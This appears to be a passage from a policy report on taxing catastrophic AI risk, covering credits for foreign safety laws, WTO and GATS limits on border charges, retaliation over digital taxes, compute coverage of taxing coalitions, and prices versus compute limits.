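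No one has measured how much any of the five laws reduces catastrophic risk, so the next table gives only a reasoned guess at the credit each might earn.

| Law | Compliance cost | Measured risk reduction | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Substantial, for testing and security | Potentially the largest, if the Commission enforces it | Strongest case |
| California | Small, mostly for documents and reports | Small unless publicity changes behaviour | Partial at most |
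| New York | Little beyond California's | Little beyond California's, though reports arrive sooner | Partial at most |
| Illinois | Adds audit fees from 2028 | Audits could provide the evidence for a lower charge | Stronger once audits begin |
| China | Potentially very large if delay counts | Probably small for catastrophic risk | Weak, despite checks before launch |

Scott Alexander estimates that safety testing would cost a large developer $25 million, which would earn it a credit of one-eighth of a $200 million levy. Credits would be far larger if they also covered sales lost to regulatory delay. Suppose a model would have earned $10 billion evenly over two years, but a regulatory review took up the first six months, about as long as Baidu waited to release ERNIE Bot. The developer would be credited for $2.5 billion in lost sales, more than 12 times the levy, even if the review did nothing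 to prevent a catastrophe.

Credits could also overlap. If a company writes one safety framework to satisfy California, New York and Illinois, Home should give one credit rather than three, because the framework reduces the danger only once.

The most promising approach is to deduct foreign taxes from Home's charge dollar for dollar and to credit safety rules only to the extent that they reduce measured harm. Foreign laws would still affect the evidence a developer has. A developer with independent audits could use them to show that its charge should be lower than Home's default, while one whose government required only a published framework would have less evidence to offer.

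### Rules on paper and political favours

Foreign safety rules are harder to verify than foreign taxes, because a tax payment leaves a bank record but a safety rule may go unenforced. The EU has had this problem with personal data, which companies can send freely to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down decisions recognising American arrangements, because those arrangements did not protect Europeans well enough from US government surveillance. Home could reduce the risk by giving credit only after seeing how a law worked in practice, and by making recognition expire unless the foreign regulator could show that it had enforced the law.

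Foreign could also tax a developer in name only, collecting $200 million and returning it as cheap computing power. The EU's rules subtract compensation from the credit, but a general subsidy for AI data centres would be harder to connect to the tax than a rebate named after it.

Recognition also invites favouritism. The EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse in 2019 during a dispute over a broader treaty, not because Swiss supervision had deteriorated. Home might similarly accept an ally's weak AI law and reject a rival's stronger one. World trade law restricts such discrimination, and Home could limit it further by publishing its criteria in advance and letting developers from unrecognised countries prove that their own systems are safe.

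### Developers who choose the cheapest regime

If Home recognises both the weak and the strict rules in the example, a developer saves $50 million by choosing the weak ones, and expected harm is $80 million higher. Foreign governments that want to attract developers would then compete to offer the weakest rules that Home accepts.

Even if Home recognised only the strict rules, its developers would have a reason to leave. A developer that took the same precautions in Home would spend $60 million on them and pay $100 million in tax on the remaining harm. It would avoid the tax by moving to the recognised country. The EU's carbon exemptions prevent this by requiring the other country to charge the carbon price as well. An AI exemption would need the same condition, which no current safety law meets.

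## What world trade law allows

Foreign governments could challenge a border charge under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) applies to goods such as chips and servers, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies to most AI that customers use over a network. Both agreements allow countries to tax a dangerous activity but limit their power to tax foreign suppliers more heavily than domestic ones. No WTO panel appears to have ruled on an AI tax, so the best guide is how panels have treated other taxes and regulations.

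### Charges on chips and servers

Under Article II of GATT, members promise not to exceed a maximum tariff on each product they have listed. The United States, the EU, China and many others have set that maximum at zero for most chips and computers. A new tariff on chips would therefore usually break the rules.

Article II:2(a) permits a charge on imports equivalent to an internal tax on the like domestic product, if the tax complies with Article III:2. Article III:2 prohibits a country from taxing imports more heavily than like domestic products. If imported and domestic products are not alike but compete directly, the country can't tax them differently to protect domestic producers.

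In the earlier chip tax example, Home charged chipmakers $5,000 per chip and importers $3,000. Importers pay less than domestic chipmakers, so the charge should be lawful. Home could probably also charge for chips inside imported servers, because Article II:2(a) allows charges on the articles from which an imported product is made. The importer of a server with eight chips would owe $24,000. The closest precedent is a 1987 dispute over the American Superfund tax on chemicals, in which a GATT panel let the United States tax imported substances according to the taxable chemicals used to make them.

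Article II:2(a) would not justify a charge on imported chips if Home taxed training instead, because domestic chipmakers would pay no tax for the charge to match. It is unclear whether Home could charge for the computing that a foreign carmaker used to design a car, because governments have long disagreed about border charges for inputs, such as energy, that do not end up in the product. Russia's 2025 complaint against the EU's carbon border charge could clarify the rules, but it does not appear to have led to a ruling.

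A charge that breaks these rules may still be lawful under an exception. Article XX permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, and measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources. A carbon charge could rely on either, but an AI risk charge could rely only on the first. Article XXI permits action that a country considers necessary for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States insists that each country may judge for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels disagreed in 2022, when they rejected the US security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

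### Which AI services the rules protect

GATS divides trade in services into four modes, which Hebous and colleagues define. The examples apply them to AI.

| Mode | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service crosses the border | A customer in Home uses a model on servers in Foreign |
| 2 | The customer goes abroad | A traveller from Home buys an AI service while in Foreign |
| 3 | The supplier has a local branch or subsidiary | A Foreign developer's subsidiary sells AI in Home |
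| 4 | The supplier sends people | A Foreign developer's engineers install a model in Home |

National treatment, in Article XVII of the GATS, is the rule most likely to affect a border charge. It requires a country to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than its own like services and suppliers. Unlike the GATT rule, it applies only to the sectors and modes of supply the country has listed in its schedule of commitments, subject to any conditions it wrote there.

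A separate rule against discriminating between foreign countries applies to nearly all services, whether or not Home has made a commitment on them. Home couldn't charge a Chinese developer more than an American one simply because it was Chinese.

The developer in the earlier example trains in Foreign, makes a fifth of its $10 billion of sales in Home and owes Home a proportional charge of $40 million. If Foreign complained, a panel would first have to classify the service. It is probably mode 1, because customers in Home use the model over a network, but the sector is less obvious. Most countries wrote their schedules in the 1990s, using categories such as data processing. A general chatbot might fit that category, while a model that gives medical advice might count as a health service.

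Home could argue that generative AI is too new to fall under any earlier commitment. China made a similar argument about its commitment on distributing sound recordings, saying it had meant only physical recordings. In 2009, the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, rejected that argument and held that the commitment included distribution over the internet.

The panel would then check whether Home had made a commitment for that sector and mode. If not, Home would have no duty of national treatment. But most rich countries have made broad commitments on computer services, and a commitment can cover more than a government intended. In 2005, for example, the Appellate Body ruled in a case brought by Antigua that an American commitment on recreational services included online gambling.

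### Whether unsafe training makes a service different

If Home has a commitment, the panel would next ask whether the foreign service is "like" a domestic one. If the two were not alike, Home could charge a careless developer's service more without breaching national treatment. Panels judge likeness mainly by whether the services compete. They consider what the services do, how people use them and what customers prefer. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a product's danger to health can help distinguish it from a safer substitute, partly because the danger can influence what customers buy.

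Some differences in safety show up in how an AI service behaves. In NIST's jailbreak test, for instance, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with far more malicious requests than the American models did. A WTO panel might accept that these services behave differently.

A developer's carelessness during training is a weaker argument that its service is not "like" a careful developer's. A customer gets the same answers whether or not the developer protected the model from theft or tested it for signs that it might escape control. Customers also have little reason to pay for such precautions, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. That is the reason for a corrective tax, but it also means that careful and careless developers' services probably compete directly and are therefore "like".

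Home should therefore assume that the services are alike and charge every developer by the same formula. The developer of a dangerous foreign model would then pay more than the developer of a safe domestic one because of the model's expected harm, not its origin. If foreign developers were less careful on average, and so paid more, a panel might still find that Home had treated them less favourably. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body focused on how a measure affected competition and left the government's reasons to be considered mostly under the exceptions.

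### When a charge treats foreign developers worse

The table compares two equally dangerous developers, one that trains in Home and one that trains in Foreign. The first owes a $200 million levy in Home, and the second would have owed the same if it had trained there. Each makes a fifth of its sales in Home. The results are predictions based on the text of GATS and past rulings.

| Home's policy | Home developer pays | Foreign developer pays | Likely result under national treatment |
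|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional border charge | $200m | $40m | Lawful |
| Whole levy as a condition of selling in Home | $200m | $200m | Uncertain, because foreign developers usually sell less in Home |
| Whole levy, with half refunded to Home's developers | $100m | $200m | Probably unlawful |
| Whole levy, with export refunds for Home's developers | $40m | $200m | Probably unlawful |

Default charges are another risk. If Home let its own developers submit actual figures but charged foreign ones a default, it would repeat a mistake the United States made with petrol. American rules let most domestic refiners measure pollution against their own past performance but held foreign refiners to a fixed standard. Venezuela and Brazil complained, and the United States lost the case in 1996. A default is much safer if any foreign developer can replace it with verified figures.

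### Exceptions for health and security

If the charge breached national treatment, Home could try to justify it under Article XIV of GATS, which permits measures necessary to protect human life or health. A panel would weigh how important the aim was, how much the charge helped achieve it and how much the charge restricted trade. It would also ask whether a less restrictive alternative was available.

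Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important, so Home's main difficulty would be proving that the charge helped. In a small market, as in the example of the four training runs, a proportional charge may not stop any training, while charging the full amount mostly drives developers out of the market, which restricts trade far more. The EU or the United States would have a better defence than a small country, because a charge in a large market is more likely to change what developers train.

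Home would also have to show that it was not discriminating arbitrarily between countries with similar conditions or disguising a trade restriction. The United States lost the gambling case on this point. It had banned remote betting to protect public morals, but one of its laws appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. Home would face a similar objection if it taxed foreign developers but exempted its own defence contractors. It could more easily defend giving credit for foreign safety rules if it based the credit on evidence rather than alliances.

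Article XIV also lets countries treat foreign suppliers differently in order to collect direct taxes, such as taxes on profit. A levy on training is not a tax on profit, so this exception would probably not help.

The security exception in Article XIV bis is much like the one for goods. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a panel interpreted an "emergency in international relations" as something like armed conflict, severe tension or general instability. The gradual growth of AI risk does not fit that description well. Home could more easily point to military rivalry with a particular country, but it would then have to explain why it also charged developers from friendly countries.

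### The moratorium on digital customs duties

In 1998 WTO members promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. They kept renewing this moratorium until their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The Director-General said the moratorium would expire at the end of that month, according to the WTO's account of the conference, reproduced in SUFE's *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues*.

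The Office of the United States Trade Representative said in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension of the moratorium to the end of 2030, which the other 164 members had accepted. Talks in Geneva in May also failed. Another meeting in October ended without a decision, and the moratorium remained lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

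Some countries have made narrower promises. *US, 18 other nations forge limited e-commerce moratorium after WTO stalemate* (Dress, 2026) reports that 19 countries agreed in May to continue the moratorium. Hebous and colleagues put the number at 23 in July.

A separate e-commerce agreement includes a permanent ban on such duties. It has 67 participants, but opposition from other WTO members has kept it out of WTO law, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The United States disputes the Director-General's authority to act as the agreement's official keeper, while the EU defends that authority.

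The moratorium applied only to customs duties, which IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) describes as tariffs and other customs-related charges. It did not cover internal taxes such as VAT, which many countries required foreign suppliers of online services to collect while it was in force. It would therefore have allowed an ordinary tax on all AI services sold in Home.

A border charge is harder to classify. It applies only to models trained abroad, as a customs duty would, but it matches a tax on training in Home. In a 2008 ruling on Chinese charges on car parts, the Appellate Body found that a customs duty is due because a product is imported, while an internal charge is due because of an event inside the country, such as a sale. Home could make its position safer by charging every AI service sold there and deducting any tax it had already collected on the model's training.

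The moratorium's expiry therefore matters mainly for charges on foreign AI that have no domestic counterpart. Even for these, regional and bilateral trade agreements still bind many countries. Hebous and colleagues found that no country had introduced digital customs duties by July. One reason may be that the duties would raise little, about 0.01 to 0.33 per cent of total government revenue in the estimates they cite, while VAT on the same transactions could raise as much or more.

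### Export refunds and subsidies

WTO law lets countries refund indirect taxes, such as sales taxes, on exports. The refund must not exceed the tax on the same product sold at home. In the chip example, the $3,000 refund is less than the $5,000 tax, so it should not count as a subsidy.

Refunding a profit tax because a company exports is a prohibited export subsidy. In 2000, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in the EU's favor against American tax breaks on export income. A windfall tax on developers' profits would therefore be a poor choice for a government that wanted to give refunds on exported chips or servers.

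The detailed subsidy rules apply only to goods. Article XV of GATS commits members to negotiate rules on service subsidies, but they have never agreed on any. An export refund on AI services would therefore probably be allowed. Output-based rebates and payments to stay in Home would also face few subsidy rules. But if Home charged foreign developers the full levy and refunded part of it to its own developers, Home would have to persuade a panel that the rebate was a separate subsidy and not just a lower tax rate.

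### When a ruling can't be enforced

A country that loses before a WTO panel can normally appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, but that body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and that the United States again refused. The United States says the Appellate Body created obligations that members never agreed to.

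The losing side in a WTO dispute can prevent a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this after the 2022 decisions on its metal tariffs. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. A Chinese complaint about a European AI charge could therefore reach a final decision, but an American complaint might not.

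The lack of a working appeals court could help Home keep an unlawful charge, but it also makes it easier for Foreign to punish a lawful one. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on extra duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States had imposed them after investigations under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets it retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair. The United States objected to the panel, but WTO rules let a country block only the first request, so Brazil can get one by asking again. The United States could still appeal against the result.

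### Retaliation over digital services taxes

Disputes over digital services taxes show how a dispute over an AI tax might develop. Many of the companies that pay digital services taxes are American, and in 2019 the United States concluded that France's tax discriminated against them. It later announced tariffs on French goods but suspended them before they took effect. In June 2025 Canada abandoned its own tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

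The dispute escalated in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on countries that impose digital services taxes and singled out European countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes the target more narrowly as EU countries that planned new taxes.

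Some governments have given way to the United States on digital services taxes. Hebous and colleagues report that several recent trade agreements commit its partners not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, in law or in effect. But Austria, Britain and France, among others, have introduced digital services taxes, and the international agreement meant to replace them has stalled.

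The United States is also using Section 301 against practices other than digital taxes. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and proposed action against them. That decision makes a threat over an AI charge more believable.

Retaliation could cost Home far more than the charge raises. Suppose Home sells $50 billion of goods a year to Foreign, and a retaliatory tariff cuts these sales by a tenth. If exporters earn a 10 per cent profit margin, they lose $500 million of profit a year, while the proportional charge in the earlier example collects $40 million over the model's life.

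### Whether taxes on foreign services are tariffs in disguise

In the Tax Foundation's *Tariffs by Another Name*, Cole argues that digital services taxes function as "quasi-tariffs". The taxes apply to revenue, so they fall more heavily on companies with low profit margins, and the same value can be taxed several times as it passes along a supply chain. Cole also objects to thresholds based on worldwide revenue, because two companies can sell the same service in the same country and only the one that earns more elsewhere pays the tax.

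Cole applies the same standard to the United States, whose tax on certain payments to related companies abroad creates many of the same distortions. Cole argues that any advantage from such taxes disappears when other countries adopt similar taxes in response, and that the United States, as the world's largest exporter of services, has the most to lose.

Governments that levy digital services taxes reply that ordinary income-tax rules give them little or no right to tax the profits foreign companies earn from their residents. Several, including Britain, presented the taxes as temporary until countries agreed on new rules. Hebous and colleagues also point out that these taxes, unlike tariffs, can in principle apply to comparable domestic suppliers. This is a fair answer to the claim that the taxes are legally tariffs, but a high revenue threshold can still exempt most domestic companies.

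An AI risk charge could avoid some of Cole's objections. If Home based it on expected harm, it would not need a revenue threshold, and a European charge would apply to Mistral as well as to OpenAI. A flat rate on sales would be more vulnerable, because it would tax revenue whether or not the developer made a profit or had trained safely.

Cole's principle that countries should tax only what happens within their borders is harder to satisfy, because a charge on foreign training depends on what a developer did abroad. But the principle works best when an activity's effects stay mostly in one country, and the effects of an AI catastrophe would not. Cole also recommends equal taxation only when there are no unusual considerations, and a large uncompensated harm to other people is the standard economic reason for an exception.

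## How much frontier compute a group of taxing countries could cover

A country that is alone in taxing AI risk has to reach foreign developers through charges that their governments can challenge or retaliate against. If those governments adopted the tax too, Home would have fewer foreign developers to charge, and developers would have fewer places to move to avoid the tax. How much a group of countries could achieve depends partly on its coverage, which is the share of the world's frontier AI compute that its tax reaches.

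### Four ways to measure coverage

Coverage depends on what the tax applies to. Imagine a data centre in Finland that an American cloud company owns, equips with chips made in Taiwan and rents to a French developer. Four governments could claim to tax it:

- Finland, because the chips are there (location);
- the United States, because the owner is American (ownership);
- France, because the developer is French (developer's residence);
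- Taiwan, because its factories made the chips (control of the supply chain).

Such mixtures are common. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity on Vietnamese territory accounts for four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's nationality nor the location of the activity is enough to give a government control.

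### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The estimate, from October 2026, relies on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (SunMedia 2026).

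Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures ownership instead. It starts with estimates of chip sales, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' reports. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. That figure excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes smuggled chips, which would raise it to about 8 per cent at Epoch AI's median estimate.

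The American shares by location and by ownership are almost equal by coincidence. The five companies have data centres in many countries, and some of the chips in the United States belong to other companies, such as CoreWeave.

Two other studies put the American share by location between two-thirds and three-quarters. Pilz and colleagues used a sample of AI supercomputers that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compared the electrical capacity of data centres that public evidence suggests are used for AI. They put the American share at 67 per cent in 2024, rising to 73 per cent by 2030 if announced projects are built.

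| What the figure measures | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, by location | 72% | 10% | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power, by owner | 71% (five companies) | 5% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Sample of AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% | March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Planned electrical capacity, by location | 73% | 5% | 2030 | Xie and colleagues |

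The projection for 2030 probably understates China's share, because it relies on plans that companies and governments have made public. The American share could also turn out lower than planned. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the American lead fragile, because power grids, permits and political opposition increasingly constrain construction in the United States while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

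These figures cover all AI computing, including chips used to run finished models or choose advertisements. The developer's country is the best available guide for training alone. Poleg added up the estimated training compute of notable models in an Epoch AI database and found that developers in the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The database includes only a selection of models and omits those whose compute nobody has been able to estimate.

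### What different groups would cover

The next table applies the four measures to five possible groups. "Allies" means the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the chip-producing countries are Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The ranges are wide because the published figures don't list most countries outside the United States and China separately. Together, those countries have about 18 per cent of compute by location and at most 24 per cent by ownership.

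| Group | Location of chips | Ownership | Developer's residence | Control of the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | At least 71% | Most frontier training | Design of most AI chips |
| EU | Well below 18% | Well below 24% | Very little, mainly Mistral | The most advanced chipmaking machines |
| United States and allies | 72–90% | 71–95% | Most frontier training | Nearly everything except China's own chips |
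| United States and China | 82% | At least 76% | Nearly all frontier training | Design of nearly all AI chips, but not the main factories |
| Chip-producing countries | Well below 18% | Well below 24% | Very little | Most advanced manufacturing |

Which group of countries could cover the most compute depends on what is taxed. With a tax based on where training takes place, the United States and its allies would cover more than the United States and China only if the allies hosted more than 10 per cent of the world's compute. With a tax based on where developers are resident, the United States and China would cover the most, because nearly all the leading developers are based there. The chip-producing countries would cover little compute with either tax, but a tax on chip production could cover most of the world's chip supply without the United States or China taking part.

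The EU has a small share by every measure except chipmaking machines. Its market is large, so it could still tax a lot of AI use, wherever the chips are located. Such a tax would affect foreign training only through the developers' European sales.

Xie and colleagues project that the ten countries with the most AI capacity will have 93 per cent of the world's total in 2030. An agreement on a tax based on data centre location could therefore start with far fewer countries than a climate treaty needs.

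### Why a small gap can matter

In carbon studies, leakage falls as the group of taxing countries grows. The remaining gap in coverage is more worrying for AI, because a single developer can operate entirely in countries outside the group.

If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 20 million. One per cent of that is 200,000, the number of chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025, when it was the world's largest AI cluster. A tax that covered 99 per cent of the world's compute could therefore miss a cluster the size of Colossus. The hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion, according to Pilz and colleagues, an amount many governments could afford.

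A cluster of that size would no longer be at the frontier, but countries outside the group could also concentrate their compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that progress depends more on how much compute a single project can use than on the national total. By its older estimates, Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China has 15 per cent and puts two-thirds of that into one national project, which would give the project at least as much compute as OpenAI.

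Even without such a project, China's developers are only six to nine months behind, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). An alliance that covered 90 per cent of compute but left out China would therefore leave several near-frontier developers untaxed. One that covered 82 per cent and included China might reduce the danger more.

### A club that penalises outsiders

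Countries have little reason to join a group that taxes AI risk if they can enjoy the reduced danger without paying. William Nordhaus's 2015 article *Climate Clubs* proposes a solution to the same problem for carbon. Members agree to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff penalizes staying out, so unlike a border charge, it doesn't depend on each product's emissions. In Nordhaus's simulations, agreements without penalties achieved little, while modest tariffs could sustain a large club at a moderate carbon price. At high carbon prices, countries preferred to stay out and pay the tariff.

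A country deciding whether to join an AI club would make a similar comparison. Suppose that joining would cancel two training runs on its territory, worth $40 million and $10 million to their developers. Each run would cause $50 million of expected harm, a tenth of it to the country's own residents. Joining then costs the country $50 million and saves it $10 million, so it stays out. But if it exports $10 billion of goods a year to members, who impose a 2 per cent tariff, and its exporters absorb half of the tariff, they lose $100 million a year, and joining becomes cheaper than staying out.

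The penalty can even leave members better off. Their customers pay the other $100 million in higher prices, but their treasuries collect $200 million. Members gain only while the tariff is low enough that trade hardly shrinks and the outsider doesn't retaliate. A uniform tariff would also break most countries' WTO commitments.

Nordhaus set out four conditions for a successful club, and AI meets them unevenly.

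| Condition | Carbon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members share a valuable benefit | A more stable climate | Lower risk of catastrophe, and perhaps access to chips |
| Membership is worth its cost to each country | Plausible at a moderate price | Plausible for most countries, doubtful for the United States and China |
| Members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply | Yes, with tariffs | Yes, with tariffs or by withholding chips |
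| No member wants to leave | Plausible while the penalty lasts | Doubtful if a short time outside could bring a decisive lead |

The penalty is the most promising part. An AI club that included the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members, which would directly reduce untaxed training and give governments a reason to join. China would have few alternatives for some years. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

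But American export controls already deny China many of these chips, so threatening to withhold them is now much less effective. To attract China, the club might have to offer chips instead. That would put more Chinese training under the tax, but it would also increase training in China.

The largest obstacle is what a country would lose by joining. If a government believes that leading in AI is worth billions of dollars a year, or that falling behind threatens its security, a tariff that costs its exporters $100 million will not persuade it to join. American companies would also pay most of the tax, since most of the compute is in the United States, although their payments would go to the American treasury.

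Leaving an AI club is more dangerous than abandoning a carbon price. A country that left the club for a year might have time to train the kind of system the club was meant to deter, whereas a year without a carbon price adds a little to total emissions. The country could also prepare in secret while still a member. Members would therefore need to inspect one another's large data centres and agree in advance on penalties for leaving.

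### Whether a coalition could resist the AI powers

The United States and China could also try to stop other countries from forming a club. Irwin and colleagues consider this objection to their token tax, a percentage added to the price of the tokens a customer uses. Because the two countries contain most of the AI supply chain, they could use economic and diplomatic pressure to block a smaller country's tax, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over digital services taxes.

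Irwin and colleagues reply that a coalition of willing countries would be much harder to block than one country acting alone. They cite the EU, which adopted its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. A group with a common trade policy can answer a threat with one of its own, and companies are reluctant to abandon its market. But both examples are regulations, and the record on taxes is mixed. Canada gave up its digital services tax under American pressure, while Britain, France and Austria adopted theirs.

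The tax Irwin and colleagues propose also depends on co-operation from companies whose government might object to it. Cloud providers would report how many tokens each AI company's models had processed. If that count was unreliable, the tax would use the average for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the United States could obstruct the tax by discouraging them from co-operating. However, a coalition of taxing countries could make reporting a condition of doing business in those countries.

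Even if a coalition survived the pressure, its tax would have been designed for another purpose. Irwin and colleagues want to replace revenue lost to automation and share AI's gains with countries that have few chips of their own. They would tax only final consumers, exempting AI that businesses sell to one another, and they suggest waiting until AI profits reach transformative levels. Both the exemption and the delay would weaken a tax on catastrophic risk.

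The argument for acting as a group still applies. If the EU, Britain, Japan and other large markets jointly required a developer to pay the whole levy on a model before selling there, a developer that refused would lose far more sales than it would by leaving any one of them. Losing those sales might be enough of a threat to make it pay the full amount, which a small country could not do alone.

### Whether only coordinated pricing can reduce the risk

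Some people would go further and say that a tax reduces AI risk only if all the important countries adopt it. The argument has three premises:

1. A catastrophe would harm people everywhere.
2. Untaxed developers can match taxed ones.
3. No country acting alone can reach untaxed developers.

The first premise is true of the catastrophes an AI risk tax is meant to prevent. But it also means that cancelling a run in Home makes everyone safer, unless another run replaces it.

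The second premise is partly true, but untaxed developers who could match a taxed developer would not necessarily train more because of the tax. One country's tax fails to reduce total risk only if risk leakage is at least 100 per cent.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China, and that each unit causes a harm of 1 in the United States and 2 in China. An American tax that cuts training there by a tenth avoids 7.2 units of harm. If activity leakage is 14 per cent and all of it goes to China, risk leakage is 28 per cent and the net reduction is 5.2. If China adopted the tax as well, also cut its training by a tenth and nothing leaked to other countries, the reduction would be 9.2. The United States acting alone would therefore achieve 56 per cent of the joint reduction. At 50 per cent activity leakage it would achieve nothing alone, and only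 a joint tax would reduce harm.

The third premise is too strong, because a tax on chip production and a charge on AI services each reach some foreign developers. The United States could also tax the American companies that host Chinese models in their data centres abroad. These measures would not reach a developer that uses chips from an untaxed maker and sells only outside Home. China could have such a developer within a few years, but its leading companies still depend heavily on Western chips.

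The premises therefore support the weaker conclusion that coordination makes a tax more effective. They would support the stronger conclusion if leakage were very high, which nobody has shown for AI, or if the main danger came from developers that no unilateral tool could reach.

### A common price, a limit or a safety standard

If governments did coordinate, they could limit the amount of training or require the same precautions instead of agreeing on a tax.

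| Agreement | What countries must settle | How a country could cheat | When it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common price | One rate and one way to measure harm | Return the tax through subsidies | Danger rises steadily with training |
| Agreed limit | The largest permitted run, or each country's total | Hide data centres or split a run | Danger rises sharply beyond some level |
| Safety standard | Tests, security measures and who inspects them | Approve unsafe models | Precautions matter more than scale |

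A common price requires countries to agree on only one number and lets each government keep the revenue it collects. A limit on each country's total training requires them to divide a fixed amount among themselves. The United States would probably want shares based on present use, while countries with few chips would object that this made their disadvantage permanent. A limit on the size of any single run avoids that dispute because it is the same for everyone.

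"Prices vs. Quantities", a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows that the choice between a tax and a limit also depends on how harm grows as the regulated activity increases. In the example of the four training runs, a $50 million tax and a limit of two runs have the same effect. Suppose that every run is worth $30 million more than governments expected, so the third is worth $70 million. It then goes ahead under the tax but not under the limit. If the third run would cause the usual $50 million of expected harm, the limit prevents a net gain of $20 million. But if it would take AI past a dangerous threshold and cause $200 million of expected harm, the tax allows a net loss of $130 million.

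This favours a limit for the most capable systems, if governments can tell roughly where the threshold lies. Inspectors could also check a compute limit more easily than a price, because chips and electricity use leave physical evidence, while a subsidy that refunds the tax may not. A price may have little effect on a developer whose government wants the model built at any cost. But a fixed compute limit would become less protective as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute.

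Safety standards might be easiest to agree on, because they don't require any country to give up its competitive position in AI. Several governments already require tests or incident reports, and shared security rules would protect each country's models from theft. But a standard would give developers no reason to exceed it or to train less. Countries could combine it with a limit on the largest training runs and let each government decide whether to tax the training that both rules allowed.
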